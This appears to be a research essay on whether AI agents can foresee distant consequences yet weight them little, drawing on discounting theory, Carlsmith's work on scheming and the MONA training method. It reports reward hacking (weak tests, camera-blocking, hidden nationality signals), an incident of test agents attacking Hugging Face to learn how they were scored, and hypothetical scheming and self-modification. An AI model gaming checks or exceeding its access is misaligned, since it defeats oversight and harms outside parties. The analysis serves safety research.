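Suppose that, according to the probes, the agent has an 80% chance of being in one square and a 20% chance of being in another. Moving up would be worth 10 from the first square and 0 from the second, which averages 8. Moving right would be worth 4 from the first and 9 from the second, which averages 5. If the agent moves right, R is 8 − 5 = 3. If it had known its position, it could have chosen the best move for that square and averaged 9.8, so uncertainty adds 9.8 − 8 = 1.8 to the loss. Okcu and colleagues call this part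 I, and the total expected loss Δ is R + I.

They calculated these quantities when the model had to answer immediately and again after it had reasoned. R fell from 0.467 to 0.268, so reasoning brought the model's actions closer to its estimated beliefs and preferences. Clearer beliefs don't explain this change, because the value of I rose from 0.214 to 0.314 and the probes located the agent less accurately after the model had reasoned. The total loss fell only from 0.681 to 0.582.

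The estimates of value are fairly weak. In new positions, they predicted 29% of the model's moves before it reasoned and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of R may therefore reflect the researchers' uncertainty about what the model preferred, especially before it reasoned.

R also can't detect when an agent gives little weight to the future. Suppose an agent prefers a pleasant nearby square to the distant goal and always moves towards that square. The method would assign the nearby square a high value, every move would fit this preference, and the measured gap would be zero. A high R suggests that the agent has trouble acting on its beliefs and preferences, or that the estimates contain errors.

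In three examples, gpt-oss-20b correctly reported that a wall blocked a certain direction and then moved in that direction anyway. Delay can't explain this, because the agent immediately wastes a step by staying where it is. The researchers asked about the wall separately, so the model may not have been using this information when it chose. Changes in the model's preferred move rarely followed a change in what it reported about the maze. In 682 cases where the preferred move changed during reasoning, the correctness of any of its reports changed in only 14.

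The text of the reasoning affected what the model chose. When the researchers added a sentence claiming that the model's second-choice move was correct, the model always switched to that move if it had been less than 70% committed to another, and 62.5% of the time if it had been at least 95% committed. A neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10% of cases. By contrast, pushing the activations towards a particular move was no more effective than a random push.

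A consequence that appears in an agent's written reasoning can influence its choice. But a probe that finds the consequence in the activations shows only that the information is there. To show that the agent has the consequence in mind, as the second condition requires, researchers would have to change that information and see whether the choice changes.

### An experiment to tell low weight from poor execution

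None of these studies measures whether an outcome counts for less because it comes later. To measure that, researchers would have to keep the task and the consequence the same and change only the delay.

Suppose an agent has 100 steps to move a company's records to a new database, and its instructions are to move as many as possible. At step 20, it finds a fault in its program that would take 3 steps to repair. If the agent leaves it, the program will fail once and the agent will lose 5 steps. The failure comes at step 24, 50 or 90 in different runs, and the agent has a schedule that shows exactly when. The repair saves 2 steps in every run. An agent that gives the later loss half its weight treats it as 2.5 steps and doesn't repair the fault.

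Researchers would first check what the agent predicts. They could copy the run just before the decision and ask the copy when the program will fail, how likely this is and how many steps will be lost. The original agent wouldn't see the question, so it couldn't influence the agent's choice. They would count a run as a failure of foresight if the copy answered wrongly. To make the agent less likely to overlook the expected loss, they would show it beside the two options in some runs.

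The test should also separate choosing the repair from doing it. In some runs, the agent would carry out the repair itself. In others, it would only choose "repair" or "continue", and reliable software would do the rest in the same number of steps. The order and labels of the options would vary at random, because the small Qwen model in the investment test chose largely by position.

The explanations predict different results:

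| Change to the experiment | Low weight on later losses | Poor execution | Inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure comes much sooner | more repairs | little change | perhaps more repairs |
| The expected loss appears beside the options | little change | little change | more repairs |
| Software carries out the choice | little change | more successful repairs | little change |
| The later loss becomes larger | more repairs beyond a certain size | no consistent change in success | little change unless the agent notices |

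The researchers could also vary the size of the later loss to estimate how much weight an agent gives it. If an agent will spend 3 steps now only to prevent a later loss of at least 6, it gives that loss a weight of about one half. Repeating this for several delays would show the shape of the discount function. The researchers could also ask the agent at step 20, and again at step 40, whether it will begin a repair at step 40. An agent that agrees at first but backs out at step 40, with nothing else changed, behaves as if it has present bias. One that refuses both times is more likely to be a steep discounter.

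A longer delay usually makes a task harder because the agent has more to keep track of. The failure at step 90 might therefore lead to fewer repairs even if the agent fully cared about it. The prediction check would catch some of these cases. A better control is to have another program do the intervening work, so that the agent makes the same number of decisions before an early failure as before a late one.

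It is also unclear whether an agent's delay should be measured in steps or in time. Ninety steps might take a few minutes, while an overnight pause adds hours but no steps, so the researchers should vary the two separately. They should also include runs in which the failure comes after the agent has finished and adds steps for another agent that continues the job. The instructions should make clear that both agents' steps count equally. An agent might repair every fault that will slow it down before step 100 but ignore those that will slow down its successor. It would then look patient in an ordinary long task, even though its motivational horizon ended with its own part of the job.

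## The argument from people to AI agents, premise by premise

No experiment has yet shown a language model that predicts a later cost, has it in mind, and gives it little weight because it comes later. The case for expecting AI agents like that still depends on an analogy with people:

1. People often foresee distant outcomes correctly.
2. They often give those outcomes little weight when they choose.
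3. So good foresight doesn't guarantee a long motivational horizon.
4. AI agents resemble people in whatever way produces this.
5. So we should expect capable AI agents with short motivational horizons.

The human evidence supports the first two steps reasonably well for familiar, unpleasant work, though the bias it reveals is small. The third step follows from them, but it only shows what is possible, and the conclusion is about what we should expect. Penguins show that a bird can have wings and be unable to fly, but they give us no reason to expect the next bird to be flightless. Support for the claim about likelihood has to come from step 4.

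### Orthogonality

We don't need evidence about people to accept that foresight and motivation can separate in principle. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called this idea the orthogonality thesis, which says that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom notes that the thesis would be supported by Hume's theory of motivation, on which beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. But the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, because an agent could have desires strong enough to override them.

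One of Bostrom's examples comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". The man cares about all his pains and pleasures except those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday, though when Tuesday came he would mind the agony as much as anyone. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could be excellent at predicting and planning either way. If we replace "on a future Tuesday" with "after the end of this week", we get an agent that could have excellent foresight but care only about the next few days.

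In a footnote, Bostrom limits the thesis to logical possibility and says it doesn't imply that any particular combination would be easy to build. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, but he goes beyond logical possibility and claims that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, both as an impractical theoretical design called AIXI and as physically possible machines. But we can't predict from either version which agents developers will end up with, and both allow a far-sighted agent as readily as a short-sighted one.

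People add a real case to these thought experiments. The separation between foresight and motivation arose in people without anyone designing it, so it doesn't require an engineer. But people are a very mild example. A person with a β of 0.9 is much closer to someone who weighs all dates equally than to Parfit's hedonist.

Bostrom also warns against assuming that an AI would share human motives. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the old science fiction magazine covers that showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently never asked why an insect would find a woman attractive. Bostrom thinks an AI could be even less like us than an alien, which would at least have evolved. Expecting an AI to be impatient because people are could be the same mistake, unless the causes of human impatience have some counterpart in how developers make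 AI agents.

### Where human impatience may come from

Most explanations of why people discount the future start with evolution, including the example of the blackbird waiting for berries and Sozou's account, in which an unknown risk of loss makes hyperbolic discounting sensible. *Optimal Short-Sighted Rules* argues that taking small rewards as they come can be the best policy for an animal, because the gains add up and more sophisticated strategies have their own drawbacks. Planning for the distant future may be a more recent addition that sometimes conflicts with this older habit. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* connects impatience with foraging, in which an animal must decide whether to keep eating from a shrinking supply or look for a better one. Committing early to a mediocre option may keep the animal from wasting time on uncertainties it can't resolve.

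Other researchers think impatience is often a flaw that natural selection couldn't remove. In *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting*, Villmoare, Klein and colleagues (2024) simulated a population of 500 individuals on a line that represents time. The population begins at a fitness peak that has just disappeared, and two new peaks lie ahead, one near and one far. Individuals never move and don't know where they are. Those closer to a peak are more likely to survive and reproduce, and their offspring appear close to them, so the population drifts over generations. The researchers moved the far peak further away, and at each distance they raised it until it drew the population past the near one.

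The population reached the later peak only if it was much higher and not too distant. Any uncertainty about the later reward made this extremely unlikely, however large the reward. Villmoare and colleagues explain that natural selection can only partly act on uncertain events. When a benefit often fails to arrive, few descendants come from ancestors who gained by waiting for it.

The simulation assumes that a population can't skip the near peak without losing its benefits, so it doesn't show how often real animals have faced that problem. All these accounts explain why impatience could have evolved, but they give much less evidence that it evolved for those reasons. If any of them is right, though, human impatience comes from hunger, predators, unreliable food and natural selection, which acts only on what has already happened. AI agents have no such ancestry, so we have to look at what shapes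 them instead, mainly human text and reward.

Language models first learn by predicting text, much of it written by impatient people, and this could pass on some of their impatience. The same text also contains pension advice, proverbs about saving and novels about people who ruin themselves in an evening. To predict all of it well, a model has to reproduce how both patient and impatient people talk, but that does not determine which of them it resembles when it acts. In the questionnaires on hypothetical money, models mostly looked more patient than people, which suggests that the text did not simply transfer the human discount rate.

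### The discount factor and the episode

After learning from text, many AI agents go through reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Training usually divides the agent's experience into episodes, such as one game of chess or one attempt at a programming task. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the actions that maximise

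r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T,

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r_T is the reward at the last step of the episode, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

This is exponential discounting, with γ in place of δ. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.37, and one 500 steps away less than 0.01. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the weight at 500 steps to about 0.61. In the server example, an agent that discounted this way with a γ of 0.9 per day would value the 20 later units at about 2.8 and spend the 2 units of effort. With a γ of 0.85, it would value them at about 1.1 and leave the server alone.

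The formula contains no β, so an agent that valued rewards exactly according to it would keep to its plans. The kind of discounting with the strongest human evidence therefore has no obvious counterpart in this part of training. A low γ would instead produce steep exponential discounting, which people don't seem to have.

The end of the episode can matter more than γ, because the formula leaves out everything that happens after step T. Villmoare's population had trouble "seeing" any distant reward. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, passes credit back from the end of an episode to the steps that led there, so it can teach an agent to make a sacrifice at step 3 for a gain at step 300. But a gain the day after the episode ends has no effect on training, however large and certain it is.

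It can be hard to tell where an episode ends in this sense. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), an analysis of whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, distinguishes the "intuitive episode", a unit that the developers find natural, from the "incentivized episode". The incentivized episode is the period over which training penalises an agent for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because no later event can have influenced the training. It can be much shorter than that, and it can also be longer than the developers think.

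Carlsmith illustrates this with an agent that makes one choice a day. It can take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the agent that acts the next day, and the developers treat each day as an episode. If the agent received a gift that morning, it ends the day with 11 units by taking and 10 by giving, and if it received nothing, it ends with 1 or 0. Taking the unit is better by 1 in both cases, so training with policy gradients, a simple method that compares actions within a day, makes the agent selfish.

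Another method, Q-learning, keeps something like a running average of the reward that has followed each action. An agent that gives often will often have received a gift the day before, so giving can have the higher average. Carlsmith describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which some agents learned to give almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored all reward from later days. Setting a short horizon in the formula therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

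### Building short-sightedness on purpose

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that makes an agent short-sighted deliberately. They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a sequence of actions that its designers would reject if they understood it. Their method, "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", sets γ to 0, so training considers only the reward for the current step. To keep the agent useful over longer tasks, an overseer estimates how much each action will help later on and adds that estimate to the reward. The agent then learns to maximise

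rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval.

In the server example, ordinary training with γ = 1 would score taking the server at −2 + 20 = 18. Under MONA, the score is −2 plus whatever the overseer adds. If the overseer thinks the server would legitimately help and adds 5, the agent learns to take it. If the overseer sees no good reason to take it and adds nothing, the agent learns to leave it alone, even though taking it would have brought in the 20 units. The agent therefore relies on the overseer's foresight instead of the foresight it would have gained by trial and error.

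Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and it received reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it received less of the measured reward but wrote code that did better on a separate set of good tests.

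In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through its tone, for example by describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. The model trained with MONA didn't do this.

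The last setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera that ended the episode when it detected a box entering the hole. An agent with a long enough horizon blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes for a double reward. An agent with a horizon of one step pushed in a single box, as intended. When the overseer's estimates were very inaccurate, the agent needed a slightly longer horizon to do well.

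Farquhar and colleagues describe their agent in almost the same terms as the smoker. They write that even if it "knows" how to carry out a hack, it won't, because it doesn't "care" about the return from a later action. But their experiments don't show that it knows. Nobody asked the MONA version of Gemini whether easy tests would make the next step easier. Both versions tried such strategies during training, and MONA didn't reinforce them. The model may have foreseen the payoff and stopped being motivated by it, or it may never have foreseen the payoff, in which case it fails the first condition.

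The method also relies on the overseer judging plans rather than results. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on what a fixed copy of the model went on to decide, the hidden signals came back. MONA also only removes a reason for training to produce long-term scheming. Farquhar and colleagues say a model could still scheme if it got the motive from somewhere else, such as a "character" its developers gave it.

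MONA is good evidence that developers could limit how far ahead training rewards an agent for looking, but not that they will. Farquhar and colleagues expect the method to reduce performance somewhat, because it rules out brilliant plans that no overseer would recognise as good. Their example is move 37 in the second game Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts took for a blunder until later in the match. Farquhar and colleagues also don't recommend MONA for current systems. If short motivational horizons depend on a precaution that its inventors think unnecessary for now, we can't call such horizons the normal result of training.

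### Goals that outlast the episode

Training with a limited time horizon can still produce an agent whose goals extend beyond it. Carlsmith imagines a model that learns to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. Its goal might become "get gold coins in these ten minutes" or simply "get gold coins", with no time limit. Both goals lead to the same reward as long as the model never has a chance to give up coins now for more coins later. Training makes rewarded actions more likely, but it doesn't determine which goal, if any, produces them.

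Evolution has been running for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected for concern about what happens in a trillion years, yet a few people try to influence the very distant future. This weakens the analogy with human impatience, because people are as good an example of minds whose goals extend beyond what they were selected for as they are of minds that neglect what they foresee.

Carlsmith gives one reason to expect such goals and one reason not to. Goals don't naturally come with a time limit, so adding one may take extra work. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may have the goal of getting it solved, whether or not that happens within the five minutes. But training penalises any long-term goal that interferes with the task. If the model spent its five minutes writing an appeal to future mathematicians because that gave the problem the best chance of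 eventually being solved, it would earn no reward, and training would make such appeals less likely.

Developers can use this to remove unwanted long-term goals. They can offer the coin collector fewer coins now in return for more next week, and train it to refuse. Carlsmith thinks this could work well as long as the model doesn't yet understand that it is in training. Once it does, a model that wanted coins forever might turn the offer down to protect its goal, so developers would learn very little from its answer.

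Carlsmith also considers whether training might lengthen a model's goals because long-term goals lead to higher reward. A model that wants to keep its goals intact for later has a reason to earn high reward now. But training works through tiny adjustments, each of which has to improve the reward. He compares this with a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future, and doubts that any tiny change to the man's brain would make him devote himself to the distant future instead. Carlsmith doesn't rule it out, because very small changes sometimes add up to surprising results in systems this complicated.

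Even the units of time are uncertain. A model in training may encounter its limit as a hundred clicks or a certain amount of text rather than ten minutes on a clock. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals beyond the episode more likely, since a goal must be limited to some period of calendar time to stay within the episode. A hundred clicks could take a month if the agent had to wait for a user between clicks.

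Carlsmith offers his arguments as tentative, and none of this gives a probability, but the arguments do change what step 4 would have to show. An AI agent might be short-sighted because its training never rewarded it for later outcomes, but that cause has little in common with the causes of human impatience. If this kind of short-sightedness turned out to be common, we would have learned that from studying training, and the smoker would only illustrate it.

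### Decades of effort and longer tasks

People also pursue aims for decades, which is an objection to the analogy. They bring up children, pay off mortgages and train for professions they won't enter for ten years. A small present bias is compatible with these long pursuits because it doesn't grow with the delay.

Some of these long efforts may depend on nearer rewards, but such rewards can't explain all of them. The engineer's work on the bridge depends on her salary, and a person who pays a mortgage every month also wants to sleep at home tonight. A retired man who plants an oak that won't be fully grown for a century enjoys planting it, but that pleasure makes little sense unless he cares about the tree. So the objection is right about step 2 if "little weight" means nearly none. The evidence from people supports expecting AI agents to favour the present somewhat, which is a much weaker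 claim than that they will have short motivational horizons.

The objection that AI companies are training agents for longer tasks is more serious, because it concerns the causes directly. *KLong* (2026) describes a method for training language-model agents on extremely long tasks. An agent that earns its reward only at the end of a long project has to act early in ways that help later, and caring about the result would be one way to do that.

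Another way would be to learn good habits. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents that learned to use the command line from examples with different maximum horizons, labeled 4K to 16K. Agents trained with longer horizons kept going after setbacks, which helped on tasks that required recovery from errors but hurt on tasks that agents trained with shorter horizons could already solve. The 8K agent completed one text-editing task in 5 of 8 attempts, averaging 13 rounds of work, while the 16K agent completed it in 3 of 8 and averaged 23. In another task, the 16K agent often had a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and broke the script while trying to fix it.

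An agent that cared more about the final result should have been better at leaving a working script alone. These agents seem to have learned to persist whether or not it served the outcome. Abilities that look alike can also come from different parts of a system. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, points out that the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can consider at once and the persistence of its memory can vary independently. None of these measures how much the agent values a later result.

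Still, the objection has some force. Carlsmith thinks month-long training episodes would make goals beyond the episode at least somewhat more likely, because the agent would be more used to reasoning about long-term consequences and better at predicting them. He admits that part of this is a hazy intuition. Even without that intuition, an agent trained to weigh outcomes over a whole month has a motivational horizon of up to a month, which is long enough for many of the plans that worry safety researchers. Training on long episodes is the clearest reason to doubt that a gap between the capability and motivational horizons would last.

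### Thinking about the future without caring about it

Some participants in AI safety forums think the analogy fails for a more basic reason, which is that an agent can't easily think about the long term without also caring about it. They start by noting that knowledge useful for short tasks carries over to long ones. An agent that only wants to move a rock out of its way in the next minute needs to understand that rocks are solid and last. It can use the same understanding to predict where the rock will be in fifty years.

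So far this supports a separation between foresight and motivation, since it explains how an agent with only near-term aims could come to predict the distant future. The disputed premise is that the skills for making things happen also carry over to long timescales. An agent moves a rock by setting intermediate goals, clearing obstacles and keeping its options open, and these methods work as well over ten years as over ten minutes. On this view, parts of the agent will therefore start to pursue long-term results. Proponents accept that an agent could foresee the distant future and care only about the near term, but they think such an agent would be very unnatural. They expect that if someone searched through programs until they had found a thousand that could think about the long term, all thousand would also care about it.

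Critics reply with the orthogonality thesis and imagine a machine that would always take one paperclip now over a hundred in a minute, even though it could predict the hundred perfectly. They also mention that plenty of clever people are short-sighted. Both sides agree that an agent like the machine could exist, so the example doesn't settle their dispute, which is about how rare such an agent would be among those that training produces.

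Clever people are better evidence on that point, though they support both sides. They show that a process not aimed at separating foresight from motivation can still do so in a mind with excellent foresight. But people who can think about the distant future generally do care about it, just somewhat less than about the present, which is roughly what the sceptics would predict. The claim about a thousand programs is an intuition, since nobody has done the search.

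The little evidence from AI is mixed. Travel plans improved after Mráz and Shenk's long-term edit, which may indicate a link between planning and patience. The selfish agents in the one-choice-a-day test point the other way, but they were too simple to think about tomorrow at all. A better test would train an agent with rewards for each day separately, then give it the same choice. The agent would have to be able to explain exactly what the next day's agent would gain. If it kept the unit without being told to maximise that day's reward, it would have foreseen the later gain without being motivated to choose it. If it gave the 10 units away, the sceptics would have their first good example.

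### Aims that come from an instruction

Most AI agents get their tasks from users, and a user can set a distant goal, such as maximising a company's profit over the next year. The agent then has a long-term aim however it was trained, so asking about its motivational horizon may seem pointless.

Carlsmith explains why developers may come to rely on such instructions. An agent could learn to maximise yearly profit by training on many year-long episodes, but there isn't enough time to run them. Developers could instead build an agent out of language models and let users supply the goal. They could also reward the agent every day for actions that look likely to raise the year's profit. The agent might then come to care about profit, or about looking good to whoever assesses it each day.

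The same difference exists among people. A fund manager can invest sensibly for clients who will retire in 2060 while caring mainly about her review on Friday. As long as her reviewers can recognise good investments, she does nearly what a far-sighted manager would do. The two managers would act differently when a risk won't show until after she has left. An instruction can therefore make an agent plan for next year without making it care about next year's outcome, and this lack of concern would show only when the user couldn't check the work in time.

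An agent's instruction may matter more for safety than its motive. If an agent wants only to follow today's instruction as well as possible, and that instruction covers the coming year, it has a reason to do whatever would help over that year, which could include gaining money or computing power. Its short motivational horizon offers no protection if following the instruction well requires planning as a far-sighted agent would.

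### What a short-sighted agent might still do

As the server example showed, discounting weakens an agent's reasons to gain resources without always removing them. Bostrom accepts that a very high discount rate would discourage an agent from investing in new technology, but he shows that discounting alone doesn't end an expansion that is worth starting. Suppose a machine costs 1 unit and returns 2 units five periods later. If δ is 0.9, the return is worth about 1.18 units to the agent at the time of purchase, so it buys the machine. A purchase a hundred periods from now hardly matters to it today, but discounting shrinks the cost and the return by the same factor, so the agent still plans to buy. If δ is 0.7, the return is worth only about 0.34 units, and the agent never buys the first machine. Steep discounting rules out investments that pay off slowly, but an agent that finds quick ones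 can keep making them indefinitely.

A modest goal doesn't guarantee modest actions either. Another of Bostrom's examples is an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could recount them to be surer that there are 32, then test whether its counting was reliable. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if checking has no downside for the agent, it has no reason to stop and could always use more resources. A deadline of tonight would limit how long this continues, but not how much computing power the agent tried to use before then.

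Carlsmith makes a similar point about an agent that wants only a high reward by the end of its episode. If the episode lasts a month, the agent has a reason to support an attempt to take control of the reward process, provided the attempt would succeed within the month.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored their work, rather than to steal the answers. If that is right, they carried out a serious attack on an outside company for a goal no more distant than a test result. They may also have had longer-term goals, but that motive doesn't require any.

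Short-sightedness can also remove reasons for restraint. A far-sighted agent considering breaking into another company's computers would weigh the investigation next week, the loss of its operators' trust and the chance that they would shut it down. An agent that cared only about finishing its task tonight could foresee all of this and break in anyway, just as the smoker foresees the damage to her lungs and still smokes.

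## Whether a present-biased agent would remove its own bias

A short motivational horizon limits an agent's actions only while the agent keeps that horizon. People who know they are impatient sometimes sign contracts to restrain themselves, and an AI agent might go further and change how it weighs the future. Whether it would want to make that change depends on its kind of short-sightedness.

Suppose a project takes 6 units of effort at time 1 and yields 10 units of benefit at time 2, and two agents consider it at time 0. The first is present-biased, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. The effort and the benefit are both in the future, so the agent gives each half weight and values the project at 0.5 × (10 − 6) = +2. At time 1 the effort is immediate and counts in full, so the project is worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 and the agent declines it.

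The second agent discounts exponentially, with δ = 0.5. At time 0 it gives the cost a weight of 0.5 and the payoff a weight of 0.25, so the project is worth 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. At time 1 the project is worth 5 − 6 = −1.

At time 1 both agents know that the project pays 10, and both turn it down because they value the 10 at only 5. Someone who saw only that decision couldn't tell them apart, but they wanted different things at time 0. If the present-biased agent is sophisticated, meaning that it foresees its own refusal, it would give up almost 2 units at time 0 to guarantee that it carries out the project. The exponential discounter never wants the project, so it has no reason to bind itself.

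Present bias therefore gives a self-aware agent a motive to make its later choices more patient, while steep but consistent discounting does not. If agents of both kinds could alter themselves, we should expect the present bias to disappear first. This is a problem for the argument from people to AI, because the best human evidence is for present bias, and people don't seem to be steep exponential discounters. The human case is therefore mainly evidence for a kind of short-sightedness that a capable agent would have a reason to remove.

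### What the agent would change

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, describe how an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might correct itself. In their example, an agent multiplies the value of a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday, it knows that on Tuesday it will have to choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the two rewards are worth 8 and 10 to it, so it wants to wait for the 30. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

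The agent could prevent this by changing its weights to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the change. If it makes the change on Monday, then on Tuesday m is 1, the rewards are still worth 8 and 10, and it waits. Its later choices follow the preferences it had on Monday. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that the agent must want its later self to choose this way, because an agent that was happy for its later self not to wait would already have different preferences.

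The altered agent grows more patient over time. On the day of the change, it values a reward 100 days away about 1% as much as an immediate one. Ninety-nine days later, it values a reward 100 days from then half as much as an immediate one.

A β-δ agent would change faster. At time 0 it already applies the same β to every later date, so if it fixes those weights, β won't affect any choice from time 1 onwards. With δ = 1, the agent that would have refused the project then gives all those dates equal weight.

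Even an extremely present-biased agent could have a reason to commit itself to gaining resources. In the server example, taking the server requires 2 units of effort and yields 20 units of output later. With a β of 0.05, taking it today is worth 0.05 × 20 − 2 = −1, so the agent doesn't take it. If taking it tomorrow would yield the same 20 units, planning to do so would be worth 0.05 × (20 − 2) = 0.9 today. The agent would therefore spend up to 0.9 units of effort today to make sure that it took the server tomorrow.

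But removing an inconsistency doesn't always lengthen an agent's horizon. Suppose an agent gives full weight to today and the next four days and none to anything later. On Monday it doesn't care about next week, although on Thursday it will. If it made Monday's weights permanent, it would never care about anything after that Friday.

### Which discount functions are stable

Strotz proved that when weights depend only on delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that lets a person keep to every plan. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended this to agents whose weights also change with age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. They proved that the agent is time-consistent exactly when

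d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards,

where α(k) can depend on the agent's age but not on the date of the reward. In other words, the agent may rescale all its remaining weights together, but it can't change their proportions.

In the project example, the exponential discounter first gives times 1 and 2 weights of 0.5 and 0.25, and later doubles both, to 1 and 0.5. The present-biased agent first gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and later 1 and 0.5, so multiplying the first pair by a single number can't produce the second.

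Some consistent agents become more patient without altering themselves. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes "power discounting", in which a reward's weight depends on the agent's age when the reward arrives. If the weight at age t is 1/t², an agent at step 1 gives a reward ten steps away less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. At step 100, the figure is 83%. The agent never abandons a plan, but its motivational horizon keeps growing. A consistent agent remains short-sighted only if its discounting stays steep as it ages, as it does with a fixed, low δ.

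Lattimore and Hutter also show how badly an inconsistent agent can do. Their agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent cares equally about the current step and the next one, and not at all about later steps. At every step it prefers to wait for the slightly larger reward, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 would collect a reward of 3/4 at the third step.

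An agent that knows it is inconsistent can avoid this without changing its preferences, by treating its later selves as other players in a game. If the agent at step 2 expects to wait again at step 3, waiting gives it nothing within the two steps it cares about, so it takes the 2/3. At step 1 it can foresee that it will take the 2/3, and wait. But taking the 1/2 immediately is also part of a stable solution, and Lattimore and Hutter see this ambiguity as another reason to give agents time-consistent discounting.

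They also prove that an agent whose discounting is nearly consistent loses little. In the project example, an agent with a β of 0.9, about the value found in people, values the project at 9 − 6 = +3 at time 1 and carries it out without binding itself. A bias this mild might last because the agent would gain so little by correcting it, but such a bias would hardly shorten the agent's motivational horizon.

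Miller and Yampolskiy think that if an AGI's preferences emerged unpredictably, they would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most discount functions are. But we can't work out how likely training is to produce each function by counting the possible ones, and ordinary reinforcement learning discounts rewards exponentially, which is time-consistent.

### Keeping goals and correcting preferences

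Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any advanced AI would try to approximate rational economic behaviour and to protect its utility function, the rule it uses to rank outcomes. His example of irrationality, in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could spend all their money travelling in circles. Other agents have an incentive to exploit such preferences, and Omohundro expects an AI that examines itself to remove these weaknesses if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

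A dealer could exploit the present-biased agent in a similar way. At time 0, the agent pays the dealer 1.5 units for a contract that binds it to the project. At time 1, it no longer wants the project and pays another 0.9 to be released. It has paid 2.4 units in total and gained nothing. An agent that foresaw the second payment would refuse the contract, and the exponential discounter wouldn't want either the contract or the release.

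Omohundro bases his argument on a theorem that agents who don't maximise expected utility are open to exploitation. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that this doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become rational. Miller and Yampolskiy also argue that time inconsistency isn't irrational in the economists' sense, because the agent can have a complete and orderly ranking of its options at every moment. In the project example, though, wanting the +2 gives the agent a reason to bind itself, even if it has no general wish to be rational.

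A drive to protect its utility function might seem to stop a present-biased agent from changing how it discounts. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent whose every action also determines the goals or decision rule it will use next. The paper proves that the agent will make only harmless changes to these if it foresees their effects and judges them by its current goals. For example, suppose a chess program discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that is always fully satisfied. It would leave its goal alone, because with the new one it would have no reason to win at chess. An agent that doesn't realise that such changes affect its later choices is indifferent to them and may damage itself by accident.

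Everitt and colleagues assume exponential discounting with a fixed discount factor, so their result applies directly to the agent with δ = 0.5, which would remain impatient. The same reasoning leads the present-biased agent to change the rule it will use later, because it has to do so to protect what it wants now. By its weights at time 0, becoming more patient would be worth +2, while staying the same would be worth 0 because it would decline the project.

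The steep discounter's stability also depends on how accurately it chooses. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) found that an agent that chooses perfectly except for having the wrong discount factor doesn't get worse when it can modify itself. But an agent that makes small errors in choosing may drift away from its original goals, and steep discounting speeds this up. Such an agent gives little weight to harm in the distant future, so even a small error can make it accept a change that causes great harm later.

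If the agent's choices can fall short of the best by an amount ε, the most it can lose after t steps is ε/δ^(t−1), up to the total value still available, where δ is its discount factor. If each step is worth at most 1 and ε is 0.01, then in the worst case the agent loses everything by step 67 when δ is 0.9, and by step 9 when δ is 0.5. Tětek and colleagues stress that real agents needn't do this badly. Still, an agent that discounts steeply might not continue to do so if it chooses slightly carelessly.

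### Giving an AI a short half-life of value

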